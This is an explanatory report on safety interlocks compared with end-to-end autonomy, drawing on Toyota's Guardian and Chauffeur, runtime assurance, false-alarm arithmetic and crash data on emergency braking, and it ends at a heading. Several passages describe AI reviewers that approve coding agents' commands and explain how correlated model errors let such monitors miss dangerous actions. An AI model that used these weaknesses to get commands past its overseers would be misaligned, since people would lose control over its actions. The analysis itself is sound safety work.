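# Safety Interlocks and End-to-End Autonomy: Two Ways to Deploy AI Safely

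## What safety interlocks and end-to-end autonomy are

A safety interlock is a narrow system that watches the actions a person or another machine proposes, and warns, blocks or intervenes only when it detects a specified danger. Examples include automatic emergency braking and the alert that appears when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly. In end-to-end autonomy, a system carries out a whole task without a person continuously supervising it, as driverless taxis and some coding agents do. Which design is safer may differ between driving, medicine and software.

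In a white paper on automated driving, Toyota (2020) described a version of each approach, called Guardian and Chauffeur. With Guardian, a person drives and the machine is meant to prevent crashes. With Chauffeur, an AI system does all the driving, and nobody on board has to oversee it or take over if it fails. Toyota intended Chauffeur for people who cannot drive because of age or infirmity, and for people who would rather not. It planned to develop both versions on similar technology for perceiving the road, predicting what others on it will do and planning a path, so the two cars could share much of their equipment and differ mainly in who drives.

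In a speech, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, Pratt (2019), who headed Toyota's research institute, described a test-track demonstration of Guardian. A vehicle pops out from behind a row of parked cars, too late for braking alone to help. Guardian alerts the driver, steers into the next lane, which is briefly clear, and then steers back to avoid an obstruction ahead. This was an ambitious version of the idea. Toyota placed ordinary emergency braking and lane departure alerts at the modest end of the same range, and most of what researchers know about interlocks in cars comes from those features.

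### What makes a system an interlock

In a factory, an interlock keeps a machine from starting while its guard is open. AI interlocks follow the same logic, but instead of a switch on the guard they use software that has to recognise a danger. Four features distinguish them.

With a safety interlock, a person or an agent proposes the action, and the interlock does not pursue a task of its own. The person might be a driver turning the wheel, a doctor writing a prescription or a programmer typing a command. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal.

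The designers specify the danger in advance, such as a collision course, a dose above a limit or a command that deletes files. Control engineers have an exact version of this called a safety filter. They write the machine's state as x and define a function b(x) that is zero or more whenever the state is safe. For a car following another, b could be the gap between them minus the distance needed to stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, describes a filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. The least restrictive kind lets every command through until the machine reaches the boundary of the safe states, then hands control to a safety controller. Another kind limits how quickly the machine may approach the boundary. Its simplest form picks, from the commands that satisfy db/dt ≥ −αb(x), where α is a positive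 constant, the one closest to the proposed command. This condition rarely matters far from the boundary, but at b = 0 it prevents b from decreasing.

It is often easier to define a danger than to detect it. Toyota borrowed Guardian's method from the flight controls of fighter jets, which translate the pilot's commands so that the aircraft stays within safe limits. Toyota found the method much harder to apply to a car, because a car's safe limits also depend on what it detects around it and what it predicts those things will do.

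An interlock is normally silent and lets most proposed actions pass. Guardian fits this description less well, because Pratt described a "seamless blend" of human and machine, with no on-off switch between them, that nudges the driver back as the car nears the edge of safety. Still, the driver would feel fully in control most of the time. Some interlocks are less silent than others, and one that interrupts every second prescription is barely silent at all. Such frequent alerts usually lead to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as the warnings accumulate.

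Finally, its authority, meaning how far it can impose its decision against the operator's wishes, is limited. A dashboard chime has no authority, while an automatic emergency brake has a good deal for a second or two but cannot drive the car anywhere. An override is when the operator goes ahead despite a warning or block.

An interlock can miss a real danger, or it can raise a false alarm by warning, blocking or intervening when there is no danger. Making its detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

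### Warning, block and intervention

An interlock can tell the operator about a danger, refuse the action, or act in the operator's place for a moment.

| | Driving | Prescribing and dosing | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A light in the mirror shows a car in the blind spot | A pop-up reports that two drugs interact | A linter, a program that scans code for likely mistakes, underlines a suspect line |
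| Block | The gear lever stays in park until the driver presses the brake | The ordering system refuses a dose above a fixed limit | A rule stops a coding agent from running a named command |
| Intervention | The car brakes before a collision | An insulin pump suspends delivery when blood sugar is falling too low | A deployment tool rolls back a release when errors jump |

The insulin pump example doesn't quite fit, because the pump acts after someone has written the prescription. Software seldom rewrites a doctor's order, and medical interlocks mostly warn or block.

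One product may do several of these things. Many emergency braking systems sound an alarm first and brake if the driver does not react. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code has "ask" rules, which make the agent stop and ask the user, and "deny" rules, which block the action. Each form fails differently. A warning works only if someone reads it and responds. A block does not need anyone's attention, but a false alarm stops legitimate work. An intervention can itself cause harm, for instance when a car brakes hard for a shadow while a lorry is close behind.

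### Autonomy, and the category in between

End-to-end autonomy means that a system operates without human supervision, however its software is built. A driverless taxi qualifies even if it runs on a dozen separate software modules. In machine learning, "end-to-end" often means a single neural network that runs from sensor input to steering output. A car with such a network does not have end-to-end autonomy if a person must supervise it.

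What counts as the whole task depends on which activities the definition includes. SAE International, an engineering body, maintains the standard vocabulary for automated cars. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes steering, speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres in the driving task but excludes choosing the destination, so a passenger who enters an address is not driving. The scheme also allows for remote assistants, who help a driverless car from a distance without driving it. Although "autonomous" remains the everyday term, SAE International avoids it, partly because even the most advanced of these systems obey users' commands.

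Partial automation is a separate category, in which a system performs a task continuously while a person must supervise and be ready to take over. An example is a car that keeps its lane and its distance on the motorway. People confuse this with autonomy because the car steers itself, and with an interlock because someone is still in the driver's seat. The industry term "advanced driver assistance systems" covers both emergency braking and some forms of continuous automation, so SAE International rejects it as too broad and imprecise for a technical document.

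With emergency braking, the person drives while the machine monitors, and partial automation reverses these roles. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, a weakness psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Toyota listed it among the difficulties facing Chauffeur, but it is a problem for partial automation, since Chauffeur by Toyota's own definition needs no human monitor.

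SAE International sorts continuous automation into numbered levels. Levels 1 and 2 are partial automation, in which the driver watches the road and supervises. The system handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2. Levels 4 and 5 are end-to-end autonomy. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular city or fair weather, and if something fails it brings the car to a safe state without help. A safe state is a condition the system can always fall back to without causing harm, such as a stopped car on a quiet road. Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions. Level 3 fits neither category well because the person may stop supervising but must take over when prompted.

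SAE International's levels of driving automation don't cover interlocks such as emergency braking and stability control, because these intervene only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. A Level 0 car, which has no driving automation, may still have several interlocks.

A level also reflects the manufacturer's intent, so no test can establish it. A Level 4 system on a prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver sits ready to intervene, and a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still officially its fallback. The level is therefore a poor guide to how well a system performs or whether anyone was watching it.

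### Three hard cases

Anti-lock brakes are an interlock that intervenes without asking the driver, and can do so many times in a single stop. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which contains the US rules on brakes, defines an anti-lock system as one that senses how fast the wheels are turning, passes the signal to a controller and adjusts the braking force to control wheel slip. The driver proposes an action by pressing the pedal, and the system intervenes only when a wheel is about to lock, which doesn't happen on most stops. The driver cannot override the system by pressing harder, so its authority is complete, but it covers only wheel slip and lasts only a few seconds.

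An aircraft autopilot does far more. It can hold an altitude, turn to a heading, follow a programmed route and fly a precision approach, according to a handbook for pilots from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. That may amount to most of a flight, but an autopilot is still partial automation because pilots are expected to supervise it. In the handbook, the FAA tells them to "maintain vigilance over the system", and its certification policy (FAA, 2022) cites guidelines under which at least one pilot should monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times.

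Aviation has a true interlock, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on safety filters, uses it as a running example. The system repeatedly projects the path the aircraft would follow if a backup controller took over. The pilot flies without interference while that path stays clear of the ground. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the backup controller takes over.

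The hardest of the three is an automatic check that approves an AI agent's commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes such a check in the coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and networks it can reach, and routine actions there run without review. It must request approval to go beyond those limits. A person ordinarily answers the request, but when Auto-review is on, a second AI agent does. This agent reads a compact transcript and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. If it refuses, the main agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row interrupt the turn.

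Anthropic has a similar check called auto mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

Taken alone, such a check is an interlock. The main agent proposes actions, most of them pass, and the reviewer can refuse a command but cannot choose the next one. The check least resembles a typical interlock in how it specifies the danger in advance. A written policy covers such things as sending passwords to untrusted destinations, but a language model has to interpret it case by case, and it is less precise than a dose limit.

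The product as a whole may be better classified as end-to-end autonomy with an interlock inside it, because the reviewer replaces the person who approved each risky step and the agent can run for hours. OpenAI calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate about the sandbox, whose limits stay the same, but the swap can also remove the last human check on an action. If the reviewer misses a destructive command, the command runs, whereas a driver may still brake when emergency braking misses a pedestrian.

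### Both designs in one product

Toyota proposed the same arrangement for vehicles. In 2018 the company announced a plan to make Guardian standard equipment on the e-Palette, a vehicle for ride and delivery fleets. Pratt explained a year later that a fleet operator could install any company's self-driving system and keep Guardian as a "redundant check". The 2020 white paper added a planned fleet of minivans that Uber's system would drive, with Guardian as the safety support. The definition of an interlock doesn't require the proposer to be human. *Safety with Agency* (2025) adapted a safety filter, a technique familiar from autonomous machines, for a person driving a race car, so that it alters the driver's actions as little as possible.

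Such a check adds little if it fails on the same occasions as the system it checks. Toyota wrote that Guardian would check Chauffeur-type systems "from another point of view", but it was developing both on similar perception technology, so if one failed to detect a pedestrian, the other might well fail too. Guardian was more promising as a check on Uber's system than on Toyota's own. Some driverless cars may have little or no separate check because, as SAE International points out, emergency braking on a car designed only for driverless use is part of the driving system rather than a standalone feature.

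### The kinds of evidence

That merging is one reason the evidence comes in separate pieces. Crash researchers compare cars with emergency braking to similar cars without it, and compare driverless fleets to estimates of how often human drivers crash. In medicine, some trials test alerts and others test software that makes the clinical decision itself. Software companies publish field data and experiments on linters, approval checks and coding agents. Accident investigators reconstruct single failures in detail, which helps explain how a design fails but not how often.

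A study that compared the two designs directly would have to give the same task, under the same conditions, to people with an interlock and to autonomous systems. For cars, two versions of the same model would have to cover the same streets for enough miles to record serious crashes, which are rare. Existing records differ in exposure, the amount of activity over which researchers count harm, because private cars with emergency braking go anywhere, while driverless taxis keep to areas their operators have chosen. Studies of interlocks also estimate what the system adds to a human driver, whereas studies of driverless fleets measure what happens without one. The required level of safety may differ too. Toyota expected that society might accept Chauffeur only if it were significantly safer than an average human driver, and that Guardian might have to meet a standard closer to "do no harm".

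## What theory says about checking, warning and blocking

A short formula gives the benefit to expect from an interlock. Suppose an operator makes dangerous errors at a rate e, the interlock detects a share d of them, and the operator heeds a share r of the warnings. The interlock then prevents a share dr of the errors, and the rate that remains is

e(1 − dr).

The two shares matter equally, so a detector that catches every danger prevents nothing if the operator ignores it. With a block, r is close to 1, so the remaining rate is about e(1 − d), though people sometimes find ways around blocks. The formula leaves out the main drawback of a block, which comes from false alarms.

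### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose doctors write 10,000 medication orders, of which 100 are dangerous. An interlock detects 95% of the dangerous orders and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All orders | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. Safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. If only 10 orders in 10,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of orders are dangerous, the detector could flag no more than about 1% of safe orders.

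The base rate is the probability of danger before any alarm sounds. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) considered the base rate of car collisions, which is so low that even a sensitive detector with a low false alarm rate will mostly warn of crashes that were not going to happen. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson reached a similar conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins, where the false alarm rate limits performance more than the detection rate does.

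If doctors heed 10% of the warnings in the example, the interlock prevents 9.5 dangerous orders and 90.5 go through. A hard block prevents 95 and lets 5 through, but it also stops 990 safe orders, more than ten for each dangerous one. The block does more harm than good if stopping a safe order does, on average, more than about a tenth of the harm of letting a dangerous one through. Stopping a safe order is unlikely to do that much harm if a pharmacist can release it within a minute, but quite possibly does if the block delays an urgent antibiotic. The 10% is illustrative, and trials of medication alerts have measured real override rates.

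In practice, r also depends on the false alarm rate, because of alert fatigue. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

A more sensitive detector can therefore prevent fewer errors. Suppose engineers raise d from 95% to 99%, and the extra false alarms lower r from 10% to 9%. The share of errors prevented then falls from 9.5% to 8.9%.

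Some alarms are correct by the designer's definition and still annoy the operator. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguished false alarms, which sound at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which sound when the algorithm judges a situation hazardous and the driver does not. Many unnecessary alarms result from their timing. An early warning gives the driver more time to respond, but as Jones pointed out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, it also leaves more time for the hazard to disappear by itself.

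Because of this problem, the designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, the fighter-jet interlock, ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. More false alarms are acceptable with lift doors, because a delayed passenger can nearly always take the stairs.

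### Checks that fail together

If two checks each miss 1 danger in 100, multiplying their miss rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss the same danger. This is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to miss a danger that the first one missed than any other danger. If both checks have miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p).

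| Correlation between misses | Dangers that both checks miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | about 11 |
| 0.5 | about 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss eleven times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent. The same caution applies to d in the first formula, which must be the share of this particular operator's errors that the interlock detects. Toyota's Guardian, for example, may detect a smaller share of Chauffeur's errors than of a human driver's.

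Engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program and the versions voted, the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The benchmark in commercial aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years.

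Developers now face the same problem when they use one language model to check another, as in Codex's Auto-review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The models' errors were correlated, and the correlation was substantially stronger between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Some of the correlation may come from the questions themselves, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models may favour them.

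Using a different kind of checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against a rubric. The two kinds tended to make mistakes on the same items, so combining them in a cascade gained little. When two checkers make the same mistake, comparing their answers does not reveal it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used pairs of contradictory claims to expose some of these cases, since two models that accept both claims in a pair must share an error. Errors in readings of the models' internal activations were at least as correlated as errors in the models' answers.

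### Simplex and runtime assurance

Another approach, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered as the Simplex architecture, is to make one component simple enough to verify. According to Foo's summary of Sha's argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability depends less on how much the components differ than on a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions running.

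Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller normally operates the machine, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A simple backup controller can bring the machine out of danger, and a monitor switches control between the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this design to deep-learning systems. Runtime assurance is the broader name for methods that check and correct a controller's actions while it operates, including Simplex and the safety filters described earlier.

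The monitor keeps the car in recoverable states, those from which the backup can still prevent a collision. Checking only whether the car is safe now is not enough, because a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. If the backup is full braking, a car at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is 25 metres.

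At each check, the system goes through four steps:

1. The main controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the car would be after that action.
3. The monitor tests whether the backup could still stop the car from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup brakes immediately.

Suppose the wall is 28 metres away and the monitor checks ten times a second. Holding speed would bring the car to 26 metres, which leaves enough room to stop, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, holding speed would bring the car to 24 metres, which is too close, so the backup takes over and brakes from 26 metres. The car stops one metre short of the wall.

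The proof of safety works by induction. The car starts in a recoverable state, and every step either leads to another recoverable state or hands control to a backup that keeps the car recoverable. The proof holds whatever the main controller proposes, so engineers do not have to verify that controller or repeat the proof when they update it. This is a large advantage when the controller is a neural network.

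For some machines, engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, as with the braking formula. For others, the monitor simulates the backup during operation, as the fighter-jet system does. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

### Gradual intervention with barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from no intervention to the backup. A filter based on a control barrier function, the b(x) of the previous section, can intervene gradually. For the car, let b be the gap to the wall minus the stopping distance. The condition db/dt ≥ −αb then becomes a limit on the car's acceleration u:

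u ≤ a(αb/v − 1).

The table applies this limit to a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with α set to 1 per second.

| Gap to wall | b | Simplex | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 60 m | No intervention | No practical limit |
| 45 m | 20 m | No intervention | The car may not accelerate |
| 35 m | 10 m | No intervention | The car must brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | Full braking at 8 m/s² | Full braking at 8 m/s² |

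A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. Passengers may prefer that to emergency braking, but the filter also intervenes in situations where Simplex would not.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so an unprotected agent may have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield that applies during both training and use. Designers supply a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the water level never falls below one litre".

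An algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the environment makes a move and the system responds. It finds every state from which the system can avoid danger forever, whatever the environment does. These states serve the same purpose as the recoverable states in Simplex. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield forbids actions that would leave it unable to stop in time. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

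Newer tools make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the formal model automatically for small grid worlds, including one where an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. On slippery ground there may be no perfectly safe action, so designers set a threshold for acceptable risk. Another of its shields assumes that an adversary will make the worst possible move, so the agent does not have to learn to escape by trial and error. An agent trained this way may be poor at avoiding the danger if someone later removes the shield.

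### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the sensors work and can detect the danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric method to find obstacles with lidar, a laser range sensor. The method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, so it is certain to detect a low one only when the car is close. This sets a maximum speed at which the guarantee holds. The proof also assumes that no sensor fails.

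A guarantee also depends on how accurate the model of the world is. Suppose the monitor in the braking example is set for a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is correct for a dry road, and allows 5 metres for the brakes to respond, so that it intervenes 30 metres from the wall. On a wet road where the car can manage only 4 m/s², it hits the wall at about 51 km/h. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still. Their guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road, which is a serious limit in a city.

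Finally, a safe state must exist, and the backup must be able to reach it. A car can often stop, while an aeroplane may have to circle and a spacecraft may need a safe orbit. Even a good backup can be dangerous at the wrong moment, so the fighter-jet system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. In medicine, withholding a drug may be as harmful as giving it. Proposals to put formal gatekeepers around advanced AI depend on the same assumptions, but danger and safety are much harder to define there.

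### Simplex and filters on learned systems

Bansal and colleagues tested their design in simulation on TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. They made the network miss a parked obstacle and ran each version ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, only the unprotected network crashed, and it did so in every run. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no version crashed, but the older safety layer, Perception Simplex, braked so readily that the car completed only one route in ten. The new version used the network's lane detection to identify which obstacles mattered, and completed seven in ten.

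Using the network's output in its own safety check could bring back correlated failure. Bansal and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails if the safety layer relies on a component that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault can then disable both. They allow the safety layer to use lane detection because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. However, both use the same sensors, so conditions such as fog could impair them together. The proof covers only cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection still works.

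Researchers have also put filters on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These models often plan several movements at once, so *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) filtered each group as a whole. In a test on a real robot, the filter steered the arm around a bottle and the robot still completed its task. Results are more mixed when engineers cannot express the danger as a distance. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a learned filter stopped a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag. This is partly because a classifier trained only to label states safe or unsafe gives little warning of danger until the last moment.

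*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's correction may also put the robot in a situation unlike any in its training demonstrations, where the controller's next proposals may be worse. The paper's remedy was to train the controller on more varied demonstrations. The simple Simplex proof holds even if the proposals are bad, but the robot needs good ones to finish the job.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

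So far we have treated the operator's error rate e as fixed, but people change when a machine takes over part of their work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this in process plants and on flight decks. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

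Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting, while one who is out of practice may overshoot in both directions and be unable to tell whether the plant or the correction is at fault. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

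Monitoring is no easier. Because of the vigilance decrement, even highly motivated people can do it effectively for only about half an hour. Keeping a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will also struggle to check those decisions.

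This argument is strongest against partial automation. A driver with emergency braking still steers and brakes on every trip, and so keeps practising those skills. End-to-end autonomy avoids sudden takeovers, though the people who maintain and assist such systems still need to understand failures they rarely see. Bainbridge still recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and she thought a reliable automatic response essential where a failure develops within seconds. She also advised that checks on human error should usually test the effects of actions rather than prescribe a sequence, because there may be several good ways to reach the same result.

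One reply is that training can preserve operators' skills. Bainbridge suggested regular manual control or simulator practice. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, and operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least experience. Another reply is that automation sometimes improves human performance. In studies she cited, people did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, although they controlled a single simple process better by hand. Pilots with an autopilot also planned more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because it freed their attention.

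### Behavioural adaptation

People may also take more risks because they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers had responded by driving less carefully. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. If that were right, an interlock would not improve safety for long unless it also changed the target.

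The first formula implies that adaptation would cancel the benefit completely if it raised the error rate from e to e/(1 − dr). An increase of about 10% would be enough for the medication warning that doctors heed 10% of the time, but doctors would have to make twenty times as many dangerous errors to cancel the benefit of the hard block. Complete cancellation is therefore plausible for a weak interlock and implausible for a strong one, at least for the danger it covers. Adaptation can also increase dangers the interlock does not cover, as when a driver who trusts emergency braking looks at a phone and drifts out of the lane.

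Critics of risk homeostasis reply that people judge small risks too poorly to keep them at a target, and that the theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the target directly. People also can't adapt to protection they don't know about. A driver may notice that anti-lock brakes help on a slippery road, but an automatic emergency brake may go years without activating. People may still adapt in part, and how much they do has to be measured. A test-track trial can show how often a brake detects an obstacle, but only crash rates on public roads reflect how drivers change their behaviour once they have it.

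## Crash data on emergency braking and driver assistance

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, a radar or both to track what is ahead and predict whether the car will hit it. The usual measure of urgency is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped car 50 metres away has 2.5 seconds. When one car follows another, the closing speed is the difference between their speeds, so a car following very closely at the same speed has unlimited time by this formula. Designers therefore also consider how hard the car in front is braking.

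There may be a stage between the warning and automatic braking in which the car adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently. In the example, a warning at 2.5 seconds is only just early enough. A driver who takes 1.25 seconds to start braking has 25 metres left, which is exactly the stopping distance at a deceleration of 8 m/s². A driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the stopped car at about 32 km/h.

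Automatic braking has no such reaction time and can start later. At speed v and deceleration a, full braking still prevents the crash if it begins when the time to collision is v/2a, or 1.25 seconds in the example. Designers often set the system to wait longer, because the driver may be about to steer around the obstacle. Moving two metres sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds, whatever the car's forward speed. Braking earlier than this may interrupt a driver who is changing lanes, and it may prove unnecessary if the car ahead turns off or speeds up. The table shows what happens if the system starts full braking 0.8 seconds before impact.

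| Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 8 m | 6 m | The car stops in time |
| 72 km/h | 16 m | 25 m | Impact at 43 km/h |
| 108 km/h | 24 m | 56 m | Impact at 82 km/h |

Real systems use various thresholds and may begin with partial braking, but the trade-off is the same. Waiting to brake reduces false alarms, but at higher speeds the brakes then make a crash less severe instead of preventing it.

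### How PARTS compared the cars

The largest studies of these systems come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the data. The carmakers help choose the research questions. MITRE publishes only combined results, so the public cannot see which carmaker's systems work best.

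PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) drew on records of 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. MITRE matched the two sets of records by vehicle identification number and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in the crash reports, including 2.1 million that had been in a relevant type of crash.

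The study had no mileage data, so it estimated exposure from how often cars were hit from behind, a method called quasi-induced exposure. A car that spends more time in traffic should be hit from behind more often, and its own emergency braking should have little effect on that. The study could then compare these control crashes with crashes in which the car hit the vehicle in front.

| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
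|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The first ratio is 58% lower than the second. Some of that gap is not due to the brake, since cars that have it also tend to be newer and may have different drivers. PARTS adjusted for driver age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, speed limit, type of vehicle, model year and several other factors. The estimated reduction in front-to-rear crashes then fell to 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The interval is narrow because the sample is very large, and it covers only random error. The adjustment moved the estimate by nine percentage points, so a factor that PARTS could not measure might well move it outside that interval.

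Every car with emergency braking in the study also had a forward collision warning, so the 49% is for the two together.

The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. This is probably a real improvement, but the later figure is less certain. By then nearly all new cars had emergency braking, which left few without it for comparison. Newer cars also tend to crash less whatever their equipment. For model years from 2020, PARTS assumed this trend had continued in a straight line from earlier years and subtracted it.

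### A check with odometer readings

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested the usual method on vehicles with known mileage. Each of the nine manufacturers supplied mileage readings for one small SUV model and one pickup model, covering 8.6 million vehicles in all. Vehicles with emergency braking hit the vehicle in front about 91 times per billion miles, and those without it about 220 times. After adjustment, the reduction was 50%, compared with 48% when the usual method was applied to the same vehicles.

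PARTS also used mileage to examine the control crashes, and found that vehicles with emergency braking were hit from behind 6% less often per mile (interval 1% to 10%). A second version of the analysis, however, was also consistent with no difference. If the brake caused the reduction, perhaps because it starts to slow the car earlier than a surprised driver would, the usual method slightly underestimates the benefit. But people with emergency braking may instead drive in lighter traffic or brake more smoothly. The odometer does not record who drove the miles or where, so PARTS could not adjust the mileage figures for driver age, weather or type of road.

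### Where emergency braking prevents less

PARTS found that emergency braking was about four percentage points less effective for every extra 1,000 pounds of rated vehicle weight, and least effective in full-size pickups. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found a 43% drop in crash rates for pickups with the technology, as Autoblog reported. Emergency braking also prevented fewer crashes with motorcycles, buses and large trucks than with ordinary cars, possibly because detectors recognise them less reliably, though the samples were small.

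PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked more closely at driving conditions. It compared the share of cars with emergency braking among those that hit another vehicle with the share among those that were hit. If emergency braking prevents many crashes, the share should be much smaller among the cars that hit another vehicle. The last column below shows the earlier ratio method applied to these shares, with no adjustment for other factors.

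| Condition | Share with braking, striking cars | Share with braking, struck cars | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |

The results for snow and ice are expected, because stopping takes much longer on a slippery surface and a system that brakes at the last moment for a dry road will brake too late. Snow may also obscure the sensors. On a curve, the vehicle straight ahead may be in another lane, which makes it harder to tell whether a crash is coming. But PARTS did not treat these differences as direct measures of effectiveness, and noted that the snow result may partly reflect regional differences in how many cars have the system.

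Older drivers also benefit less. The adjusted reduction in the 2025 study was 52% for drivers under 25 and 35% for those aged 75 and over. PARTS suggested that older people's driving may lead to more situations that emergency braking handles badly, such as another car cutting in, but had no data on this.

### Warning alone against warning and braking

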